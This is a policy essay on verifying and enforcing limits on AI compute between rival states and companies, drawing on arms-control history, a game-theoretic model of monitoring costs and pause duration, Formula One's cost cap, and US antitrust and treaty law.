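No set of checks will find every hidden chip, so the parties have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. Woolf (2011) writes in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, that no arms-control treaty is "100% verifiable". In the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also reveal smaller violations that might need a political response. In practice the two standards were similar. Paul Nitze, a negotiator for that administration, told the Senate that the administration's treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union couldn't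 secretly deploy a meaningful force.

The same standard suits AI. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning", as Daley (2026) puts it in *Proving the Negative*. A warning is also useless to a country that can't or won't act on it. Woolf reports that many analysts opposed the Cold War treaties because they expected the United States to do nothing about Soviet violations even if it detected them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify what response would deter a breach.

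### Three inspections or seven?

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections and the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven a year, and the Soviet Union was again willing to consider two or three.

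Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occur each year and ten of them are secret tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of finding a particular test | Chance of finding at least one of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

The figures are invented, and real inspectors would visit the most suspicious sites first. But even with perfect data, a scientist could only calculate the chances, and a government would still have to decide which chance was good enough.

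The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records that American negotiators rejected the Soviet figure for inspections in January 1963, calling inspections a scientific as well as a political necessity. But the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many it needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley concludes that the figures of three and seven inspections were both political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

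In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), raised the idea of a quota covering several years. With 35 inspections over five years, for example, a country could use more in a suspicious year. Khrushchev also wanted to settle the number of inspections before the procedures, while the West wanted to settle most of the procedures first. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

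Demanding more inspections can also be a way to avoid an agreement. The 1985 chapter *The politics of verification*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an example from the missile talks that began in 1969. President Nixon told his negotiators to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. His chief negotiator later wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept this.

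Daley expects similar arguments over compute and thinks they could become self-reinforcing. A state that fears spying provides less data, so its rival has more doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Daley suggests that the parties test their monitoring methods together before they take fixed positions, and state how much uncertainty remains. They could then specify in the agreement how large a breach the monitors must detect, how quickly and with what probability, making it harder for opponents to raise the standard later.

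### What deterrence costs

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much monitoring two countries need and how much they would pay for. A leads and B is six months behind. They agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research, but either could secretly break the agreement. Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

| Symbol | What happens | Payoff in the example |
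|---|---|---|
| C | Both comply | 2.5 |
| T | This country cheats and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| R | Both advance | 1.0 |
| S | This country keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan assigns survival a value of 1 and strategic control a further 4, and the countries split the value of control equally unless one breaks out. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. C is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and T is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the opening example.

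Three more quantities describe the monitoring:

- m is its intensity, the average number of findings per month while a country is cheating. At an intensity of 0.05, a finding takes 20 months on average.
- w is the response window in months. For a breach by B, it is the time B needs to catch up with A, minus the time A needs to restart its research.
- η is what each country pays per unit of m.

The condition for an agreement follows in four steps:

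1. If B cheats, the monitors find out within the window with probability 1 − e^(−mw).
2. If they do, A restarts its research and B gets R. Otherwise B gets T. On average, cheating therefore pays B e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.
3. B complies if that is no more than C. This requires m to be at least ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] measures the temptation to cheat.
4. Each country pays ηm for monitoring and would get R without an agreement. It therefore signs only if C − ηm is at least R, so m can be at most (C − R)/η.

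Steps 3 and 4 are compatible only if the window is at least ηξ/(C − R), which Gan calls the critical window. The same test applies to cheating by A, for which Gan assumes a 12-month window.

In the example, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, and η is 27. The countries would pay for an intensity of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, so the critical window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause, B needs 12 months to catch up, so a monitoring intensity of 0.032 is enough. Monitors would then take 31 months on average to discover a breach and would have only a 32 percent chance of discovering it within the 12 months. This can still deter B, because B loses 1.5 if the monitors catch it and gains only 0.7 if they don't. B can also expect A to respond, since A gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting.

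Even so, each country will race if it expects the other to. Monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why time runs out while both comply

During the pause, neither country's models improve, so A's lead stays the same. But both keep adding chips. In Gan's model compute doubles every six months, so after two years B has 16 times as much. Because of diminishing returns, its research would then go only four times as fast as at the start. B also catches up by learning from A's existing work, which extra compute doesn't speed up, so its catch-up time falls by only about half.

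| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed per month | What it costs each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Without an agreement, each country gets a payoff of 1.0. After two years, monitoring could still deter a breach, but it would cost more than either country gains from cooperating. The agreement can hold only until month 18.9, because the window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months then.

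If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and cooperation can last at least until month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before B could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than B's catch-up time even at the start, and the countries never reach an agreement.

Slow decisions also make the last date earlier. If A needs two months to restart its research after a finding, that date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

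A fixed detection deadline can become too long. If B starts cheating on the first day, detecting the breach within a year is just fast enough. If B starts a year later, it catches up in 8.61 months, so detecting the breach after ten months meets the deadline but is too late. The parties could shorten the deadline on a schedule or agree to a shorter pause.

The difference matters because longer pauses are much safer in Gan's takeoff model. If both countries comply, the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent with a 12-month pause, 7 percent with 24 months and 2.3 percent with 36, compared with 80 percent if they race. These figures again assume that the danger ends when one country finishes. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario has a five-year pause, but with Gan's numbers an agreement would stop being worthwhile in the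 second year.

### When the rivals are closer together

A country with more compute relies less on learning from its rival and can catch up sooner. Gan keeps B six months behind and varies how much of its progress comes from its own research. The first column converts that research into the compute A would need to do it:

| Compute equivalent of B's own research, as a share of A's compute | Catch-up time at the start | Last date for cooperation |
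|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (main example) | 12 months | Month 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never |

The estimate that American labs have 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs would put China at about 6 percent, if both use their compute equally well. That is close to the second row, so month 8 may be a better guide than month 18.9. An equal cap on chips would move the rivals towards the last row. It may look fairer than a cap that preserves A's lead, but with equal compute, deterring B takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would then decide whether the countries could have an agreement at all, because the critical window of 3.45 months would be shorter than B's catch-up time of 4.4 months.

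If the rivals are also equally capable, whoever cheats is ahead immediately, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breach if any lead were decisive. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a country would need to gain a decisive advantage. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, cooperation is never possible at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

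If A would win 55 percent of strategic control in an open race instead of half, B gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. The last date then falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8, or to month 2.9 if A would win 60 percent. A country that expects to do badly under an agreement must therefore be monitored more closely or offered better terms.

### Matching each other's safety research

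The countries can make cooperation last longer by making it more valuable. Gan adds a verified promise that B will do as much safety research as A for as long as both comply. In the takeoff model, the promise reduces the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of 32 percent.

Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10 percent risk, lowering it to 6.8 percent and raising C from 2.5 to 2.6. B now has less to gain by cheating, and both countries have more to spend on monitoring. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. Each further percentage point cut from the risk extends cooperation by about two months.

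Checking the safety research also costs money, and the benefit disappears if this raises the cost of monitoring by 27 percent or more. That could well happen, because research is hard to classify. Gan also assumes that safety research doesn't help either country develop stronger models. If B's safety work did improve its capabilities, the response window would shrink faster.

A could instead give B its safety findings. Inspectors then wouldn't have to classify B's experiments, but they would still need to check that B was using the findings.

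### Would freezing the number of chips stop the clock?

The window shrinks because compute grows, so the parties could limit that growth to keep it open longer. Gan doesn't model such a limit, but finds that if compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

The effect of a freeze is inferred here from Gan's equations. With no growth in compute, B would take about 15 months to catch up, whenever it started cheating. If compute doubled once a year, the catch-up time would start at about 13 months and fall to about 9 after 27 months. By then the pause would have only about 9 months left, so cooperation would remain possible for as long as the game applies.

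A freeze would be one of the easier limits to verify, and it would stop the parties from accumulating the "dry tinder" described earlier. But each country would give up the extra chips it could have used to serve customers.

Better algorithms could keep advancing AI even if nobody added a chip. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two large language models and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would come close to the fourfold yearly growth in chips that Gan assumes.

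*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives more reason to expect a freeze to help. In its model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower compute growth slows AI progress more broadly. But the model assumes that AI progress can't keep accelerating through better software alone. That assumption is least reliable once AI can do most AI research, which is when Gan's pause would begin.

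### What the dates are worth

Month 18.9 depends on the payoffs and monitoring cost that Gan chose, so it is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. No evidence shows how much a government values strategic control relative to survival. With other plausible numbers, the countries might have no agreement at all.

For example, the game's 40 percent risk from a race is half the takeoff model's 80 percent. At 80 percent, A would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably destroy both countries. B would know this, so monitoring wouldn't deter B. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make A's threat to race believable, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader carries a 25 percent risk instead, A's threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it can last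 only until month 0.1. So greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier to sustain.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and that both countries see it. But a false alarm could end an agreement that both were keeping. If there were a 2 percent chance each month of a false alarm serious enough to restart the race, the chance of at least one in 36 months would be 52 percent. The SIPRI chapter argues that between countries that already distrust each other, a false accusation does damage even after the accused has cleared itself.

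The cost of monitoring in the game covers only resources, not the secrets inspectors might learn. A country would refuse to sign even at the start if fear of spying made monitoring 74 percent more costly to it. Compute also grows at a fixed rate in the model, whatever the countries agree. A government might buy fewer chips during a pause, which would slow that growth, or stockpile them for a breakout, which would speed it up. The game also covers only a single round of decisions. If the countries expected to renew the agreement many times, each would have more to lose by cheating, and cooperation might last longer.

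Gan treats B as having won once it passes A's paused models. But even if B cheats from the first day and A waits the full 36 months, A still finishes developing its AI first, in month 39.6. B's breakout is therefore decisive only if B can use its temporary lead, for example to gain a military advantage. If all that matters is who finishes first, B has much less reason to cheat than the game implies.

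Deterrence is also a weaker goal than the "high confidence" that Nitze claimed. With the least monitoring that deters B, a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing this to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That would cost each country 5.2, but cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing. The most monitoring that either country would pay for gives a 49 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. For a 90 percent chance to be worth paying for, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 70 percent.

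They would also need to achieve that chance wherever a breach might occur. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, a rational cheater will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding a breach in time at a declared data centre but only a 20 percent chance at a secret one, their chance of catching such a cheater in time is about 20 percent. That is less than the 32 percent needed for deterrence in Gan's example, and adding sensors at the declared sites wouldn't raise it.

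## What would make a limit binding on companies and on states?

When monitoring reveals a breach, a government can penalise its own companies, but rival states can only penalise each other. Rivals have tried to limit their own strength before, with mixed results:

| Precedent | Limit | Check | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–1936 | Tonnage and gun size of warships | Declarations, attachés and spies | None, though rivals could build more | Held for battleships, while rivalry moved to other ships |
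| SALT, 1972–1986 | Missile launchers and bombers | Satellites | None, though rivals could build more | Launcher numbers held, but warheads multiplied |
| START I and New START, 1994–2026 | Launchers and warheads | Satellites, shared data and inspections | Suspension or withdrawal | Deep cuts, then a breakdown of inspections |
| Military budgets, 1930s and 1970s–80s | Money | Published accounts | None agreed | No limit, only voluntary reports |
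| Formula One cost cap, since 2021 | Each team's yearly spending | Audit by the sport's governing body | Fines, less testing, lost points or exclusion | In force, despite a breach by a leading team in the first year |

### Warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and similar large warships at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No such ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so the parties managed without inspectors. They scrapped dozens of ships and largely kept to the totals until the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

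The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total for cruisers, and all five navies began building cruisers of that size. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan, but exempted most ships under 600 tons. Japan then designed torpedo boats just below that weight and loaded them with so many weapons that one capsized in 1934. It also used its quota of light cruisers, which were limited to 6.1-inch guns, to build ships designed to take 8-inch guns later. It fitted the larger guns after the treaties expired. A company could similarly prepare to break out of a compute limit by wiring the chips that serve its customers so that they could quickly switch to training.

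Cheating on a ship's weight was harder to detect than building an extra ship. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced more than 11,000. Britain reportedly confirmed this only because one needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936.

Japan had accepted three fifths of the tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States but came to resent the limit. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of talks on a successor in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed the successor without Japan. It included an escalator clause, which let members exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so, provided they first told each other what they planned. In 1938 the three asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to answer, so they raised their own limit to 45,000. Japan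 was building the Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000. The clause let the members respond without leaving the treaty, but they had to base their response on what they suspected Japan was building.

### Missiles and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside each missile. The United States replaced older missiles with 550 Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, and 496 Poseidons, which typically carried ten. These 1,046 missiles could strike about 6,600 separate targets. The Soviet Union soon put multiple warheads on its missiles too.

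A cap on chips has the same gap as a cap on missile launchers, because better algorithms increase what each chip can achieve, just as extra warheads increased what each launcher could destroy.

The 1979 SALT II treaty dealt with part of this problem by counting every missile of a type that had been tested with several warheads as if it carried several. Auditors could similarly count every chip able to train large models as if it were training one. The Senate never approved the treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union both said they would observe its limits, which President Reagan abandoned in 1986.

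The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) capped warheads two decades after the cap on launchers. It limited each side to 6,000 under its counting rules, down from more than 10,000. The two countries exchanged data and admitted inspectors, and both met the final deadline in 2001. START I's successor, New START, let inspectors choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Counting warheads required inspections that the Soviet Union had refused for decades.

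The penalty for a breach was mostly the loss of future cooperation. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a treaty on missile defences prohibited it. The United States made the radar's removal a condition for a new strategic arms treaty. Under that pressure, the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989, six years after the discovery, and agreed to dismantle the radar.

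### Military budgets

A limit on military spending covers all weapons, so it avoids the problem of rivalry moving from one weapon to another. The League of Nations' disarmament conference studied such limits in the early 1930s but produced none. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that the permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 percent, but this did not produce a limit either.

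Governments could hide military spending in civilian ministries. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet defence budget was 77.3 billion roubles, almost four times the earlier official figure.

Even honest accounts are hard to compare, because countries pay different prices. Suppose A has an expensive volunteer army and cheap factories, while B has conscripts and expensive factories:

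| | A's forces | B's forces |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Tanks | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost at A's prices ($50,000 per soldier, $5 million per tank) | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost at B's prices (10,000 crowns per soldier, 10 million crowns per tank) | 21 billion crowns | 13 billion crowns |

Two states can each truthfully claim that the other's military forces cost more. UN experts responded to this problem by designing a standard form for reporting military spending, which governments have been able to fill in voluntarily since the early 1980s. Two states that set a minimum amount of money for AI safety spending would face the same dispute.

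### A spending cap with a referee

Formula One has capped its teams' spending since 2021, when the limit was $145 million plus adjustments. The cap excludes marketing and the pay of drivers and the three highest-paid staff. Teams submit accounts to the sport's governing body, the FIA, which can demand further records.

The FIA found that Red Bull had wrongly left out or adjusted £5.6 million of costs for 2021, including some catering and employers' social-security contributions. The team had reported spending below the cap but was £1.9 million, or 1.6 percent, above it. It accepted a fine of $7 million and a 10 percent cut in its aerodynamic testing for a year.

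The cut in testing is the more useful idea for AI. Formula One also caps wind-tunnel time and the computing that teams use to simulate airflow, and gives the champion the least. Red Bull's allowance fell from 70 percent of the standard amount to 63 percent. This left the team with less testing to improve its future cars, whereas a rich team can simply pay a fine. But the penalty came in October 2022, ten months after Red Bull's driver had won the 2021 drivers' championship, and he kept the title.

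Formula One's cost cap works because every team needs to compete in the championship and the FIA controls entry to it. The US government can play a similar role for American AI companies, but no comparable authority exists over the United States and China.

### What changes with chips

Several of these lessons should apply to compute. Parties that cap one thing can expect their rivals to improve whatever the cap leaves out, and a spending limit needs an auditor who can settle disputes over how spending is categorised. The naval and missile treaties are less reliable guides to timing. Under the Washington treaty, navies could normally replace a battleship only after 20 years, so a ton of battleship represented much the same fighting power throughout the treaty's life. But a developer can build a data centre in months, and software changes alter what a chip can do.

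Battleships also earned no revenue, so cutting the fleet saved governments money, and relieving taxpayers was part of the treaty's appeal. A cap on AI chips costs companies revenue, which gives them more reason to lobby against it. Navies could scrap a battleship that broke the rules, but a developer can keep a secret copy of a forbidden model after inspectors have switched off the chips that trained it.

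### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

If A and B are American companies and each promises to use no more than 500,000 chips for capability research, their agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a coordinated pause as such an agreement.

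A safety argument may not help even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient about a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders, but thinks few companies would want to spend years in court finding out. A losing company pays three times the damage it caused, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve.

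The legal risk grows with the features that would make a limit work. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but also nothing to hold a company to its decision.
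- If each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. One company's failed test still restricts the others, however.
- If the companies promise each other to pause, the risk is much higher. Their rules on notification, verification and penalties help prove that an agreement exists.

Some lawyers are more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies should have talked about developing joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight, a US law firm, expects courts to view joint investment in safety research more favorably if each company sets its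 own timetable. This reasoning may protect shared tests, but a compute cap is hard to describe as a side effect because restricting compute is all it does.

A joint minimum for safety spending is probably less likely to break competition law than a cap, provided it stays a minimum. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they cooperated on exhaust-cleaning technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. A promise to spend at least 10 percent of compute on safety leaves A and B free to compete by spending more. The safety band discussed earlier, with a maximum of 20 percent, would limit that competition and be more like the carmakers' agreement.

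On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed the essay, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies on public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* notes that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own. A signed cap would give such plaintiffs a stronger case, because accepting a number is much more specific than endorsing an essay.

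### What existing exemptions cover

The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* protects joint research, testing and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government within 90 days of signing pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, so a $1 billion loss to customers would cost them $1 billion plus interest and legal costs instead of $3 billion. A and B could therefore run a joint safety laboratory. But the protection doesn't cover most agreements that restrict a partner's other research or production, as a compute cap would.

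Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on mobilising industry, comes closer. Under the U.S. Code, the process has four main steps:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence and invites companies to draft a voluntary agreement.
2. The companies draft it at meetings that include the Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), or their delegates.
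3. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would do.
4. A federal employee attends every meeting to carry it out. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it, and they can end it sooner.

A company sued over such an agreement can then defend itself by proving that it followed the rules and the agreement's terms. Until 1975 the President could grant companies outright immunity, but Congress replaced that with this narrower defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) says the defence probably doesn't cover claims under state consumer-protection laws. Subscribers to a slower AI service might bring such claims.

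The section might cover a compute cap, since its text refers broadly to helping provide for the national defence. But its title refers to expanding production, and the pandemic agreement that the Congressional Research Service describes was meant to increase medical supplies. The section would also protect only companies that chose to take part, so a rival could stay out and exceed the cap.

### What the government could add

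Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects them of trying to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and has offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Both officials' remarks appear in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

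Officials could instead publish guidance or review a particular plan in advance. They have had no general guidance on cooperation between competitors since they withdrew it in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption, but many would welcome guidance. A 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a possible model. It reassured companies they could share technical information about threats, but it didn't cover output or release dates. Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it, so it wouldn't stop a private lawsuit, though judges may find it persuasive.

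A statute would solve more of the problem. If Congress ordered every leading developer to stay below a cap, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, as Felstead points out. Companies may also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has long held that antitrust law allows competitors to petition the government jointly. The law would also bind developers that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective method of pacing.

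The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that regulation would burden newcomers and so protect companies like Anthropic. How much a compute cap would do this depends on its design. An equal cap would let smaller companies catch up, as it would weaker states. A freeze at current levels or free permits based on past use would protect the leaders. Heavy reporting duties could also hurt small companies, so the law could exempt those far below the cap.

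The statute would also need a penalty that a leading developer couldn't treat as a business expense. If a secret training run would earn a company $20 billion and auditors have a 50 percent chance of discovering it, a fine would have to exceed $40 billion to deter the company. The government could instead make the company delete the model and reduce its compute for the following year. The FTC set a small precedent for deletion in 2021, when it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete algorithms it had developed with improperly obtained photos.

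### Promises that one company makes alone

A company can avoid the antitrust problem by limiting itself without an agreement. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised a pause if the company's models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic needed no one's permission to make the change and owed no penalty for it.

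The prisoner's dilemma described earlier would predict this, but one revision by one company is limited evidence, and companies do sometimes hold back alone. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. Such pauses can deal with a particular danger, but rivals can't rely on a company to pause again.

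By June 2026, Anthropic was instead saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

### Commitments that wait for rivals

Anthropic's statement resembles a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only when named rivals make it too. In the opening example, A gets 15 if it holds back alone, 30 if both race and 45 if both hold back. With a promise that applies only once B has signed, A gets 30 if B refuses and 45 if B signs and both comply. A therefore loses nothing by signing first. The two could leave their signatures with a third party that activates both on the same day.

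If a limit takes effect only once named rivals accept it, nobody risks going first, but members may still be tempted to cheat afterwards. An outsider can race ahead if the condition names too few rivals, and any one of them can block the agreement if it names too many. The 1936 naval treaty lowered the maximum size of battleship guns from 16 to 14 inches, on condition that the other Washington powers accepted the change by April 1937. Japan didn't, so the limit went back to 16. The Montreal Protocol instead took effect once at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. An AI agreement could similarly require members to hold, say, 90 percent of the world's AI chips, but it would still have to name the United States and China.

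A promise with a vague condition can let everyone wait for others to act first. The European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent by 2020, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the higher target. Anthropic's offer also leaves open who the other developers are and what would count as slowing down. If companies made these terms precise by exchanging numbers, they would move closer to the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids. They could avoid this by addressing the offer to Congress and supporting a cap that applied to all of them.

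### How states could bind themselves

A US president can make a treaty with the consent of two thirds of the Senate, an agreement approved by simple majorities in both houses of Congress, or an executive agreement on presidential authority alone. Congress approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers by the second route, through a joint resolution. An executive agreement is the fastest, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Senate consent gives a promise more political weight but does not make it permanent. President George W. Bush left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, after giving the six months' notice it required.

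A limit agreed between states would not necessarily bind companies. Governments usually need domestic law to turn it into duties for each developer, with licences, audits and penalties. The United States did this for the Montreal Protocol by dividing its national quota of ozone-destroying chemicals into allowances for individual producers. China's government could probably instruct its developers more directly, but that would also make it easier to grant a secret exception. The United States and China would therefore each have to check the other's chips as well as its laws.

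If one state breaks the limit, the other can suspend its own obligations. International law permits this after a serious breach of a treaty, and the parties could agree in advance how far the suspension should go. If state B hid 50,000 chips, for example, state A could use 50,000 more until B shut down the hidden ones. This punishes B without ending the agreement over a small breach. However, A needs idle chips to respond quickly, and matching B's chips doesn't undo what B has already learned.

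New START shows how one party's suspension can lead the other to cut back its own cooperation. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. Both said they would stay within the numerical limits, but each had lost much of its ability to verify the other's compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026.

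### When compliance serves each party

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett argues that without a world government to enforce it, a treaty is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In a simple example, ten identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 3 to every country. If all ten cut, each gains 30 − 10 = 20. But a country that cuts alone gets 3 − 10 = −7, so none would cut alone. Four countries can form a stable agreement, in which each gets 12 − 10 = 2. If one left, the remaining three would each get 9 − 10 = −1 by cutting, so they would stop, and the country that left would end up with 0. A fifth country wouldn't join, because it gets 12 outside the agreement and would get only 15 − 10 = 5 inside. The stable agreement therefore produces a total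 gain of 80 across the ten countries, compared with 200 if all of them cut.

An agreement between two rivals is easier to sustain because neither can leave and still benefit from the other's restraint. If each cut were worth 6 to both, each rival would get 2 while both complied and 0 after either left. This works only if each can see the other leave and leaving can't bring a decisive advantage, as the response window requires.

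Treaties can also change the payoffs. If members in the ten-country example imposed trade restrictions that lowered each outsider's payoff by 8, the fifth country would get only 4 by staying out, so it would join, and so would the rest. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. It also began with unusually favourable payoffs. The US government estimated that even if the United States alone cut its use of the chemicals, the benefits to Americans would be worth more than a trillion dollars and the costs would be about $21 billion.

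The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases lacked both advantages. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, but it could avoid this by not accepting a target for that period. Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew in 2011.

Compute restraint probably lies somewhere between the two, depending on whether governments fear a disaster more than they fear coming second.

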